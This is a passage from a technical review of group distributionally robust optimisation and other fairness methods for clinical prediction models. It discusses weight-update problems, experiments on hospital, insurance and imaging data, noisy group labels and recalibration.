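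The problem also occurs in ordinary group DRO. *CTC-DRO* (2025), on speech recognition across languages, describes how group DRO gives too much weight to groups whose training loss stays high. To counter this, it makes the update smaller for a group that already has a large weight. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights, because the weights sometimes collapsed onto a single hard group when data were scarce and the weights changed quickly. With such a penalty of strength τ, the weights settle at values proportional to exp(g_k/τ) instead of drifting without limit. With τ = 0.1, the AUROC rule would give B a weight of 0.70.

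Both remedies only limit the damage. To remove the cause, g would have to measure the gap between each group's AUROC and the best AUROC any model could reach for that group. A developer could estimate the best AUROC by training a separate model for each group, but the estimate would be poor for the small groups that need it most.

### Small differences and small batches

Metrics differ in scale, so a value of η that suits one may be useless for another. Among the Stanford age bands, AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.89. With η = 1, a difference of 0.16 doubles the ratio between two groups' weights in about four batches. Calibration errors are much smaller, with an ACE of 0.0065 for Black patients against 0.0027 overall, and a difference of that size takes about 180 batches to double the ratio. With η = 0.01, the lowest value Pfohl and colleagues tried for their objectives, it would take about 18,000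 batches, but their training runs stop after at most 15,000.

A developer can raise η for calibration or divide each group's value by the average over the groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) divides losses this way, so that the update depends on how hard a group is relative to the others. In the three-group example, this division would turn ACE values of 0, 0 and 0.10 into 0, 0 and 3, and C's weight would rise to 0.909 in one step. If the model were nearly calibrated in every group, the division would magnify differences that are mostly chance.

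Sampling noise is a serious problem because the algorithm estimates g from one batch at a time. Pfohl and colleagues use batches of 512 patients, which contain on average about 20 Black patients and 0.4 deaths among them. About two in three batches contain no deaths among Black patients, so AUROC is undefined for that group. When there is one death, the estimate depends entirely on how that patient ranks against about 19 others.

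Pfohl and colleagues also tried batches with the same number of patients from each subgroup. With five racial and ethnic groups, each batch has about 102 Black patients and an average of two deaths among them, but one batch in eight still has no deaths in that group. Balancing is not enough for age, because a balanced batch has about 85 patients aged 30 to 44, and about three in five batches contain no deaths among them.

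Sampling by outcome as well as by group would ensure that every batch has some deaths. AUROC compares patients who died with patients who did not, so it does not depend on how many of each the batch contains. But a model trained with log-loss on batches with too many deaths will overestimate everyone's risk unless each patient's loss is reweighted to match the true death rate.

Small batches bias ACE upward as well as making it noisier. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the earlier approximation gives a chance error of about 0.025 for 20 patients with a 2% death rate and 0.007 for the roughly 270 White patients in an ordinary batch. The first figure is about four times the real error that Pfohl and colleagues measured for Black patients. A rule that used these estimates would shift weight to the smallest groups simply because they are small.

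*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a study of heart scans, reported a similar problem with a loss that measures the overlap between two outlines. A group's loss is not the average of its members' losses, which made group DRO unstable, so the team trained with cross-entropy instead. With the flexible objective, this problem affects only the weights. A developer could reduce it further by measuring the metric every hundred batches on the patients held out for early stopping. At Stanford, that would be about 26,500 people, including roughly 1,000 Black patients with about 20 deaths among them. This is much better than one batch, but 20 deaths is still a small number.

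### The calibration version remains untested

Pfohl and colleagues tested the flexible objective only with AUROC. They suggested a version with a calibration metric as future work, but nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026.

The most closely related methods are applied after training. Multicalibration, described earlier, corrects a finished model's scores in many overlapping groups, and *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the set of populations a robust method guards against corresponds to a set of groups to calibrate in. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) describes a recent method by Yang and Jin that applies the idea of group DRO to a fixed model. The method adjusts the sets of possible answers that the model returns so that they contain the right answer often enough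 in every group. This guarantee does not make a predicted risk of 10% mean that one patient in ten has the outcome.

The missing version would probably bring only modest gains. If a group's scores are too low, as in group C, raising them already lowers the log-loss. Extra weight on C helps only if something else limits the model, such as having too few patients from C or being too simple to fit C and the other groups together. In the second case, improving predictions for C makes them worse for another group. Recalibrating C's scores separately would correct the error without changing other groups' scores, provided each patient's group is known when the model is used.

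### Training on AUROC itself

The alternative is to put AUROC into both steps. Yang and colleagues do this with the two within-group and two cross-group AUROCs of a pair of groups, and try to raise the lowest of the four. To give the model update a slope, they replace each misranked pair with a smooth loss, much as smooth net benefit replaces the jump at the treatment threshold:

R(a, b) = average over pairs of ln(1 + exp(−(f₁ − f₀)))

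Here f₁ is the model's raw output for a patient from group a who has the outcome, and f₀ is its output for a patient from group b who does not. The loss is 0.69 when the two outputs are equal, 0.13 when f₁ is higher by 2, and 2.13 when f₁ is lower by 2.

1. Give each of the four terms a starting weight equal to its share of all pairs, so that the first objective is the smooth version of overall AUROC.
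2. Draw a batch with patients from every combination of group and outcome.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the four losses.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(η · R) and renormalise.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that allow some non-convex models, the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the worst of the four smooth losses. They describe this in their conclusion as convergence to the optimal solution, which overstates the result, since such a point need not be the best one. The result applies to the training data, and they leave performance on new data to future work. The number of steps grows with the eighth power of the precision, so halving the tolerance can take 256 times as many steps. The proof also assumes a smooth objective, but the network in their experiments has kinks.

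None of the four datasets is clinical. They are used to predict income (Adult), who will take out a deposit (Bank), reoffending (Compas) and unpaid credit (Default). The groups are men and women in Adult and Default, two age groups in Bank and two racial groups in Compas. The table compares the method with an earlier one that penalises the gap between the cross-group AUROCs. Each figure is an average over 25 runs, and the ratio is the lowest of the four AUROCs divided by the highest.

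| Dataset | Overall AUROC, gap penalty | Overall AUROC, minimax | Ratio, gap penalty | Ratio, minimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Bank | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.836 | 0.858 |
| Compas | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Default | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.952 | 0.968 |

The minimax method has the better ratio on all four datasets, though the difference on Adult is tiny. It kept more than 99% of the overall AUROC of a model trained only to maximise overall AUROC, and did slightly better than that model on Compas and Default. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they started training from that model's parameters. A method that forced all four AUROCs to be equal achieved similar ratios but lost much more overall AUROC.

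The ratio measures the gap, though, while the method is meant to raise the lowest AUROC, so the ratio can improve because the highest AUROC falls. In an experiment with synthetic data, the method did help the badly served group, partly by lowering the scores of patients with the outcome in the other group. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable because those scores were high to begin with. On the Adult dataset, training on the two within-group AUROCs alone narrowed the gaps only slightly, and training on the two cross-group AUROCs alone could leave the within-group gap in place.

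### Why the result need not be calibrated

The smooth loss depends only on differences between outputs, so adding 5 to every patient's output would not change the loss. The outputs are therefore not probabilities, and Pfohl and colleagues say they keep log-loss in the model update for this reason.

The outputs are missing a constant, and changing the loss weights can also make the same output mean different risks in different groups. Suppose the model is flexible enough to minimise all four losses and knows each patient's group. Within each group, its outputs then equal the log-odds of the true risk plus a constant. The difference between the groups' constants depends on the weights of the two cross-group losses. For two groups of 1,000 patients with outcome rates of 20% and 10%, the starting weights are in the ratio 200 × 900 to 100 × 800, or 2.25 to 1. At that ratio, both groups get the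 same constant, so the same output means the same risk in both.

If patients with the outcome in the lower-rate group too often rank below patients without it in the higher-rate group, the algorithm moves weight to the second term and the constants diverge. Once the two weights are equal, a patient in the higher-rate group needs odds 2.25 times as high as a patient in the lower-rate group to get the same output. A patient with a 36% risk in the higher-rate group gets the same output as one with a 20% risk in the other, so a hospital with one place left could not use the output to choose between them.

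Recalibrating each group separately would restore the true risks by removing the constant shift, but this would reopen the cross-group gap that the shift had closed. Kallus and Zhou found this conflict when they rescaled scores in the Framingham data, and training cannot avoid it. The flexible objective doesn't create this shift when the model is flexible enough, since minimizing log-loss moves every group's predictions towards its true risks whatever the weights.

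Two related methods address different problems. *FairPOT* (2025) aims to reduce the gap between cross-group AUROCs, not to raise the lowest value. *DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) protects AUROC against small changes to individual examples, such as image corruption, and does not consider subgroups.

### When the group labels are wrong

All these methods require each patient's group label during training, and in hospital records that label is often wrong or missing. The "Other" category in the Stanford data combines American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients with patients who declined to answer and patients whose race nobody recorded.

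Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, try to make AUROC training robust to errors in protected-group labels. They maximise overall AUROC on the condition that no within-group or cross-group AUROC exceeds it. Overall AUROC is a weighted average of these values, so the condition can hold only if they are all equal. The method therefore targets differences among these AUROCs rather than the worst-case value.

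To allow for wrong labels, it requires the condition to hold for every population of pairs within a distance γ of the recorded one. The team proves that if a model meets the condition for the recorded groups, no AUROC for the true groups exceeds the overall value by more than γ. They also show that γ need not exceed the share of pairs with a wrong label if the errors leave each group's share of the pairs unchanged. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, 19% of pairs contain at least one error.

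The guarantee limits how far a group can be above average, but it is a much weaker limit on how far a small group can be below. Suppose one of the AUROCs has a weight of 0.04 in the overall figure and γ is 0.02. All the others could be 0.02 above the average and this one 0.48 below it, and the guarantee would still hold.

The team flipped between 10% and 50% of the group labels in Adult, Bank and Default. They measured the violation, which is the largest difference between any of the four AUROCs and the overall AUROC. The table gives the results at 10% and 50%, with overall AUROC in brackets.

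| Dataset and labels flipped | AUROC maximisation | Yang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, 10% | 0.079 (0.916) | 0.035 (0.906) | 0.033 (0.906) |
| Adult, 50% | 0.077 (0.913) | 0.038 (0.901) | 0.032 (0.898) |
| Bank, 10% | 0.157 (0.929) | 0.125 (0.915) | 0.088 (0.904) |
| Bank, 50% | 0.157 (0.929) | 0.123 (0.915) | 0.088 (0.904) |
| Default, 10% | 0.070 (0.776) | 0.030 (0.754) | 0.019 (0.765) |
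| Default, 50% | 0.072 (0.777) | 0.027 (0.753) | 0.024 (0.745) |

Wu and colleagues' method has the smallest violation in every row. On Bank the advantage is large, but overall AUROC is about 0.01 lower. On Adult the advantage is between 0.001 and 0.006 across the five noise levels, while the violation under plain AUROC maximisation, which doesn't use the groups in its objective, varied by 0.012 between those levels. With only three runs for each setting, the advantage on Adult may be due to chance.

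Wu and colleagues say that the older methods get worse as the noise increases, but these figures show little of that. With the method of Yang and colleagues, the violation rose slightly on Adult and stayed level or fell on the other two datasets. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information about the true groups, because each dataset has only two groups and half of the labels are flipped at random. Yet both methods still cut the violation on Adult by half or more. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than information about group membership, perhaps from the way these methods restrain the model in general.

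For image data, the team estimated the share of wrong labels with a pre-trained model that compares pictures with text. A hospital can't check recorded race or ethnicity this way, but it could ask a sample of patients and compare their answers with their records. This would also show which groups the errors affect most.

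## What happened when robust objectives were tested on patient records

There is no proof that weighting groups by AUROC during training will make a neural network perform better for its worst-off group, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Pfohl's group at Stanford published two in 2022, one on hospital records and one on insurance claims, and pooled training was hard to beat in both.

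### Five predictions from hospital records

The hospital experiment covered five tasks. Three used the Stanford admissions described earlier and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or be readmitted within 30 days. The other two predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. One used 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, and the other used 30,680 patients in eICU, which covers hospitals across the US. Pfohl and colleagues defined subgroups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time, and compared pooled training with four alternatives.

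- Stratified training fits a separate model to each subgroup.
- Balanced training draws equal numbers of patients from every subgroup for each batch.
- Worst-case model selection tries many settings and keeps the model with the best worst-group log-loss or AUROC on held-out patients.
- Group DRO came in five forms. Its weights followed log-loss, log-loss with one of two corrections for group size, log-loss minus the rate-only log-loss, or AUROC.

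The team judged every model by AUROC, ACE and log-loss. They used the same resampled test patients to compute each model's difference from the one trained on pooled data, which removes much of the noise the two models share. The table lists the clearest improvements in predicting death at Stanford.

| Method | Metric and group | Pooled training | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | ACE, Black patients | 0.0065 | −0.0035 (−0.0089 to −0.0005) |
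| Stratified | ACE, age 18–29 | 0.0063 | −0.0030 (−0.0052 to −0.0006) |
| Stratified | ACE, age 30–44 | – | −0.0027 (−0.0044 to −0.0016) |
| Selection on worst-case AUROC (race and ethnicity) | AUROC, everyone | 0.827 | +0.0072 (0.0013 to 0.016) |
| Selection on worst-case AUROC | AUROC, "Other" race or ethnicity | 0.84 | +0.013 (0.0025 to 0.027) |
| Selection on worst-case AUROC | AUROC, women | 0.85 | +0.0070 (0.0002 to 0.015) |
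| Group DRO | ACE, age 75–89 | 0.0068 | −0.0037 (−0.0057 to −0.0005) |

Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, to about 0.0030. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.0025 in a group of this size, so little of the remaining error could be removed. But the original error was only about two-thirds of a percentage point, and recalibrating the group's scores might have fixed it without retraining.

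Some of these gains are probably luck. With 13 subgroups, three metrics and six alternatives to the baseline, there are 234 comparisons. If no method made a difference, about six of the 95% intervals would still lie entirely on the side of improvement. The gain for patients aged 30 to 44 is more convincing than the others because its interval is far from zero.

Selecting models on the worst-case AUROC across subgroups raised overall AUROC by about 0.007, whichever attribute defined the subgroups, but it did not achieve its purpose of raising the worst-case AUROC. It also increased the overall calibration error. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so selecting on it can favour a model whose scores are too extreme. The team selected the baseline on average log-loss and did not try selecting on overall AUROC, so the gain may come from selecting on AUROC rather than from focusing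 on the worst-case subgroup.

Group DRO did not help, apart from the small calibration gain in the oldest age band. Its five forms performed similarly when the groups were defined by sex or by race and ethnicity. With age bands, calibration error and log-loss rose and AUROC fell, particularly for younger patients. Performance fell most with the form steered by AUROC and least with the form that subtracts the rate-only log-loss.

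The problems with the weight update described earlier are a plausible explanation. The oldest age band's high death rate shifts weight away from younger patients unless the rate-only log-loss is subtracted. If a batch contains few deaths among younger patients, its AUROC estimates would move the weights largely at random.

The evidence for group DRO was no stronger on the other four tasks. For long stays, stratified training and some forms of group DRO improved overall calibration but not log-loss. For readmission, no method improved on pooled training. On both intensive care databases, pooled training was best overall, in the worst case and in each subgroup. Across all five tasks, the simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO and needed less tuning.

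### Cardiovascular risk in 5.8 million insured patients

In the insurance experiment, Pfohl and colleagues tested whether robust training would improve decisions about statins. They used Optum's database of US insurance claims to find 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no cardiovascular disease and no statin prescription. The outcome was a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary heart disease within ten years.

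The ten-year outcome is unknown for about 82% of these people, because they left the insurer, died or started a statin first. The team gave extra weight to patients with known outcomes to represent similar patients who dropped out. This assumes that, among patients with similar records, those who drop out have the same risk as those who stay. The assumption fails if doctors prescribe statins because of risk factors that don't appear in the claims.

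After weighting, Pfohl and colleagues estimated outcome rates of 8.3% for Asian patients, 13.6% for Black patients and 25.3% for patients with chronic kidney disease. They also examined subgroups defined by sex, by sex combined with race and ethnicity, by diabetes and by rheumatoid arthritis.

The researchers compared pooled training with stratified training, with training that penalized differences between each subgroup's AUROC or log-loss and the overall value, and with group DRO guided by AUROC or log-loss. For the penalties and group DRO, they chose the settings with the best worst-case value of the metric used in training.

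Pooled training usually gave the highest AUROC in every subgroup, and separate models came close in the larger groups. The penalties and group DRO never improved a subgroup's AUROC and usually lowered it substantially, though AUROC-steered group DRO lowered it the least. Its position was reversed in the Stanford age comparison, but the two experiments differ in outcome, subgroups and size, so the cause is unclear.

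The pooled model modestly overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. Separate models, the AUROC penalty and group DRO steered by AUROC were often better calibrated than the pooled model in some subgroups.

The team then computed net benefit at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Stratified training and AUROC-steered group DRO gave small gains for some subgroups, but no method did so consistently. When the team moved each threshold to the score at which the observed risk was 7.5% or 20% (calibrated net benefit), no method beat pooled training in any subgroup. The gains had therefore come from better calibration near the threshold. A hospital could get the same improvement by correcting the pooled model's scores or threshold.

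The gains were small because only patients near the threshold are affected. Suppose patients with a score of 7.5% have a true risk of 6%. Under the team's assumption that a statin prevents 27.5% of events, treating 1,000 of them would prevent 16.5 events but cause harm equivalent to 20.6 events. The net loss is about four events per 1,000 people, and it falls to zero when the true risk is 7.5%.

### The cost of equalising error rates

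In the same study, the team tested a penalty for violating equalised odds, the version of separation that applies to decisions. Equalised odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be the same in every group. Their main penalty compared the distribution of scores in each subgroup with that in the whole population, separately for patients with and without the outcome.

At its two weakest settings, the penalty improved calibration and left log-loss and net benefit nearly unchanged, but AUROC began to fall. Stronger settings shrank the differences in error rates towards zero, as intended, but AUROC kept falling in every group. Calibration and log-loss were also worse at the two strongest settings. Net benefit fell clearly in every group at both thresholds.

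Under a strong penalty, the scores clustered around the outcome rate, which is about 11% in this population. When everyone's score is close to 11%, error rates are equal across subgroups because everyone gets the same treatment. A doctor using a 7.5% threshold would treat nearly everyone, and one using a 20% threshold would treat almost nobody.

Moving the thresholds to correct for miscalibration recovered most of the lost net benefit, but it also undid the equality in error rates, which then varied between groups at least as much as under pooled training. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, had already found similar drawbacks when they trained models with fairness penalties on hospital admissions, including about 8 million from insurance records. The penalties worsened performance, and the same score came to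 correspond to different risks in different groups even when the absolute calibration error did not change.

### Why pooled training was hard to beat

Both experiments used large datasets and flexible neural networks whose inputs included age, sex, race and ethnicity. Such a model can learn a different relationship for each group if the data support it. As explained earlier, reweighting the groups doesn't change the best possible predictions, so it can help only when something else keeps the model from reaching them.

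Reweighting can also waste data, leaving the model with far less information for learning what all patients have in common. A standard formula for the effective number of patients divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The Stanford training set has about 132,600 patients. Giving the five racial and ethnic groups equal total weight cuts the effective number to about 67,600. If group DRO puts 60% of the weight on Black patients and 10% on each other group, the effective number falls to about 13,900.

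Some of the remaining error comes from the records, which may not contain enough information to separate patients who will die from those who won't, and changing the training weights can't add that information.

The intervals are also wide enough that the experiments could have missed real gains. For the "Other" group, which had about 180 deaths in the Stanford test set, the interval for the AUROC gain is about 0.025 wide. Black patients had 41 deaths, so their interval would be roughly twice as wide, and an AUROC gain of 0.02 could easily go undetected.

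The design may also have put group DRO at a disadvantage. In the hospital experiment, the team fixed the network's size, learning rate and dropout (a method that limits overfitting) at the values that suited pooled training. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needed much stronger measures against overfitting than usual. Early stopping provides some of that protection, but tuning these settings separately for group DRO might have helped.

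Research that introduces new methods often has the opposite bias. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large study in which reweighting did no better than pooled training on most real datasets. The researchers attributed earlier reports of success to poorly tuned baselines.

Pfohl and colleagues note that robust training might help simpler models, smaller cohorts or groups that make up a tiny share of the data. They also note that the hospital experiment used one attribute at a time, which could hide problems in combinations of attributes or in unlabeled subgroups, and that their conclusions about net benefit assume that outcomes are recorded equally well in every group and that the clinic can treat everyone above the threshold.

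### Later tests on medical images

Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, trained a network to detect high blood pressure from 80,966 photographs of the retina. Its AUROC was 0.71 overall but 0.55 for people aged 70 and over, the worst age group. They kept the same core settings for every method and compared the methods on the worst subgroup value and the gap between subgroups in AUROC, accuracy, precision and recall. The table gives averages over three runs in which the methods targeted age.

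| Method | Worst AUROC | AUROC gap | Worst accuracy | Worst precision | Worst recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.639 | 0.724 | 0.643 |
| Group DRO | 0.47 | 0.147 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.659 |
| Separate final layer for each group | 0.60 | 0.101 | 0.658 | 0.702 | 0.743 |
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.664 | 0.699 | 0.768 |

Group DRO left the AUROC gap unchanged and slightly improved worst-group recall, but it lowered worst-group AUROC to below chance. The gap did not reflect this harm because AUROC also fell in the better-served groups. Giving each age group its own final layer improved every subgroup metric except worst-group precision, but it slightly lowered overall performance and did little to reduce differences between assessment centres. The oldest group had only about 200 test images, and the standard deviation of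 its AUROC across runs was about 0.04, so small differences in the table mean little.

Alloula and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reduced the disparities. They note that MEDFAIR, a 2023 benchmark of medical imaging tasks, also found no method that consistently and significantly beat pooled training.

Group DRO also showed no advantage over pooled training in two other papers on image models. *Fair Distillation* (2024) reports an overall AUROC of 0.893 for group DRO and 0.900 for pooled training on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images. A small loss in overall AUROC would be acceptable if the worst-off group gained. But *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), whose datasets include photographs of faces, reports worst-group scores 0.3 to 1.1 points lower for group DRO than for pooled training in four comparisons.

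Group DRO did better when the measure of success was equal error rates. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, argue that two groups can have similar AUROCs while a shared threshold misses more disease in one and raises more false alarms in the other. They measured the disparity like this:

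Disparity = 1 − ½ · (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

Disparity here is calculated from the lowest and highest true positive rates and false positive rates across groups. On 82,282 chest X-rays, group DRO reduced the average disparity across age, race and sex from 0.25 to 0.16, while overall AUROC fell by 0.008. On 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma, it reduced disparity only from 0.35 to 0.32, a change within the standard errors.

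The team's own method did better, with disparities of 0.13 and 0.23 and AUROC losses of 0.007 and 0.006. In each batch, it finds the group whose diseased patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalises the network if these patients' scores overlap with those of patients with the opposite diagnosis. The team tuned the penalty's strength on validation images to balance the disparity against overall AUROC.

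Some changes lower the measured disparity without helping anyone. Suppose the model detects 80% of cases in one group and 90% in another, with false positive rates of 5% and 10%. The disparity is 0.31, and the false positive rates account for about four-fifths of it. If the first group's false positive rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the disparity falls to 0.06, although more healthy people in that group get false alarms.

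Kurian and colleagues also chose the decision threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This is the same as maximising net benefit with a treatment threshold equal to the outcome rate. For the eye scans, where 52% of the images show glaucoma, this choice treats a false alarm as slightly worse than a missed case, which few eye doctors would accept. Their measures also don't test calibration, which got worse in the insurance experiment when error rates were equalised.

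Such levelling down also happens with real records. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested three ways of reducing bias in models for opioid addiction treatment, and all three improved the ratios of error rates between subgroups. But the method that adjusts each subgroup's threshold often did so by worsening the true and false positive rates of every subgroup compared.

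### Survival models, where robust training helped more

The best evidence for group DRO on patient records comes from prostate cancer. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 US patients, 13.2% of whom were Black. They stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, and judged success mainly by a cross-group C index, which compares each patient in a group with patients outside it.

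| Group | Pooled training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.707 |

Performance for White patients fell very little from its value of 0.699 under pooled training. To protect the overall fit, the team added the whole cohort to group DRO as an extra group, so that training would give the cohort more weight if average performance got worse.

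The network had only 32 units in each layer, so it may have lacked the capacity to fit every group at once. Pfohl and colleagues had thought robust training might help simpler models like this one. Leaving race out of the inputs may also have mattered, because the model then cannot learn directly that patients with similar records have different risks in different groups. Adding race to a pooled model would be an obvious comparison, though some clinicians would object to using it.

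The cross-group C index can improve because the model ranks Black patients better against one another, or only because it places them better relative to other patients. Do and colleagues also define within-group C indices and calibration measures, but prioritize the cross-group value because it measures whether risk levels are comparable between groups. A doctor telling a patient his chance of surviving ten years needs calibration more than either kind of ranking.

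Results in survival analysis can also depend heavily on the metric researchers use to choose a model's settings. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares a standard Cox model with robust versions on FLC, a dataset of blood tests and deaths. Its measure of group unfairness between men and women was 0.191 for the standard model. For one robust version, it was 0.070 when the settings were tuned on the C index and 0.002 when they were tuned on a fairness measure. A result like 0.002 needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy, because the unfairness measure compares average predicted hazards between groups, and a useless model that predicted the same hazard for everyone would score a perfect zero.

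### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Group DRO protects only the groups specified in training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that an omitted group may do no better under robust training than under pooled training, and may do worse.

Suppose three equally large groups have true risks of 10%, 10% and 50%, the third group has no group label, and the model gives everyone the same score. Pooled training sets the score at 23%. Robust training over the two labelled groups sets it at 10%, which is correct for them but makes the error for the unlabelled group much larger.

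Some methods try to find the missing groups. Just Train Twice, compared with other methods in *Beyond Metadata* (2026), trains a first model briefly and treats the patients it misclassifies as a stand-in for the neglected group. The paper also runs group DRO on groups discovered from the images. The groups a developer chooses may matter as much as the method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests this by training 306 models on four datasets with different subgroup definitions. It evaluates them by overall AUROC, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap, which would not detect a change in calibration that left the decisions unchanged.

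### Collecting more data instead

If training methods cannot help, Pfohl and colleagues recommend better data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested a version of this that hospitals can carry out, adding records from elsewhere. They used 12 eICU hospitals and the admission departments in MIMIC-IV. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, added 1,000 from the same or another source, and measured accuracy on 400 test patients.

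The effect of adding data varied by subgroup. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for the "Other" group. At another, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients, even when the extra records came from the same hospital. Neither the number of patients added from a subgroup nor their similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted which subgroups would gain.

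Some of this variation is noise. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of 400 test patients and the model classifies 85% of them correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about six percentage points. Averaging over five folds might reduce that to about 2.5 points, still enough to hide a modest effect or make one appear where none exists.

Tan and colleagues found a strong link between a subgroup's accuracy and its "mean discrepancy", the difference between the share of patients the model flags and the share who have the outcome. Part of that link is arithmetic, because the discrepancy equals the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the number of patients, and so can never exceed the error rate. A large discrepancy therefore guarantees low accuracy, but accuracy can also be low when the discrepancy is small, because false positives and false negatives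 can cancel out.

In their comparison of remedies, combining added data with recalibration by isotonic regression gave the best results for subgroups. This fits the insurance experiment, where better calibration accounted for every gain in net benefit. It also suggests that a hospital with a pooled model and a poorly served subgroup should recalibrate first, since recalibration takes little effort and needs no new patients. The hospital can then check on its own held-out patients whether each new source of data helps that subgroup.
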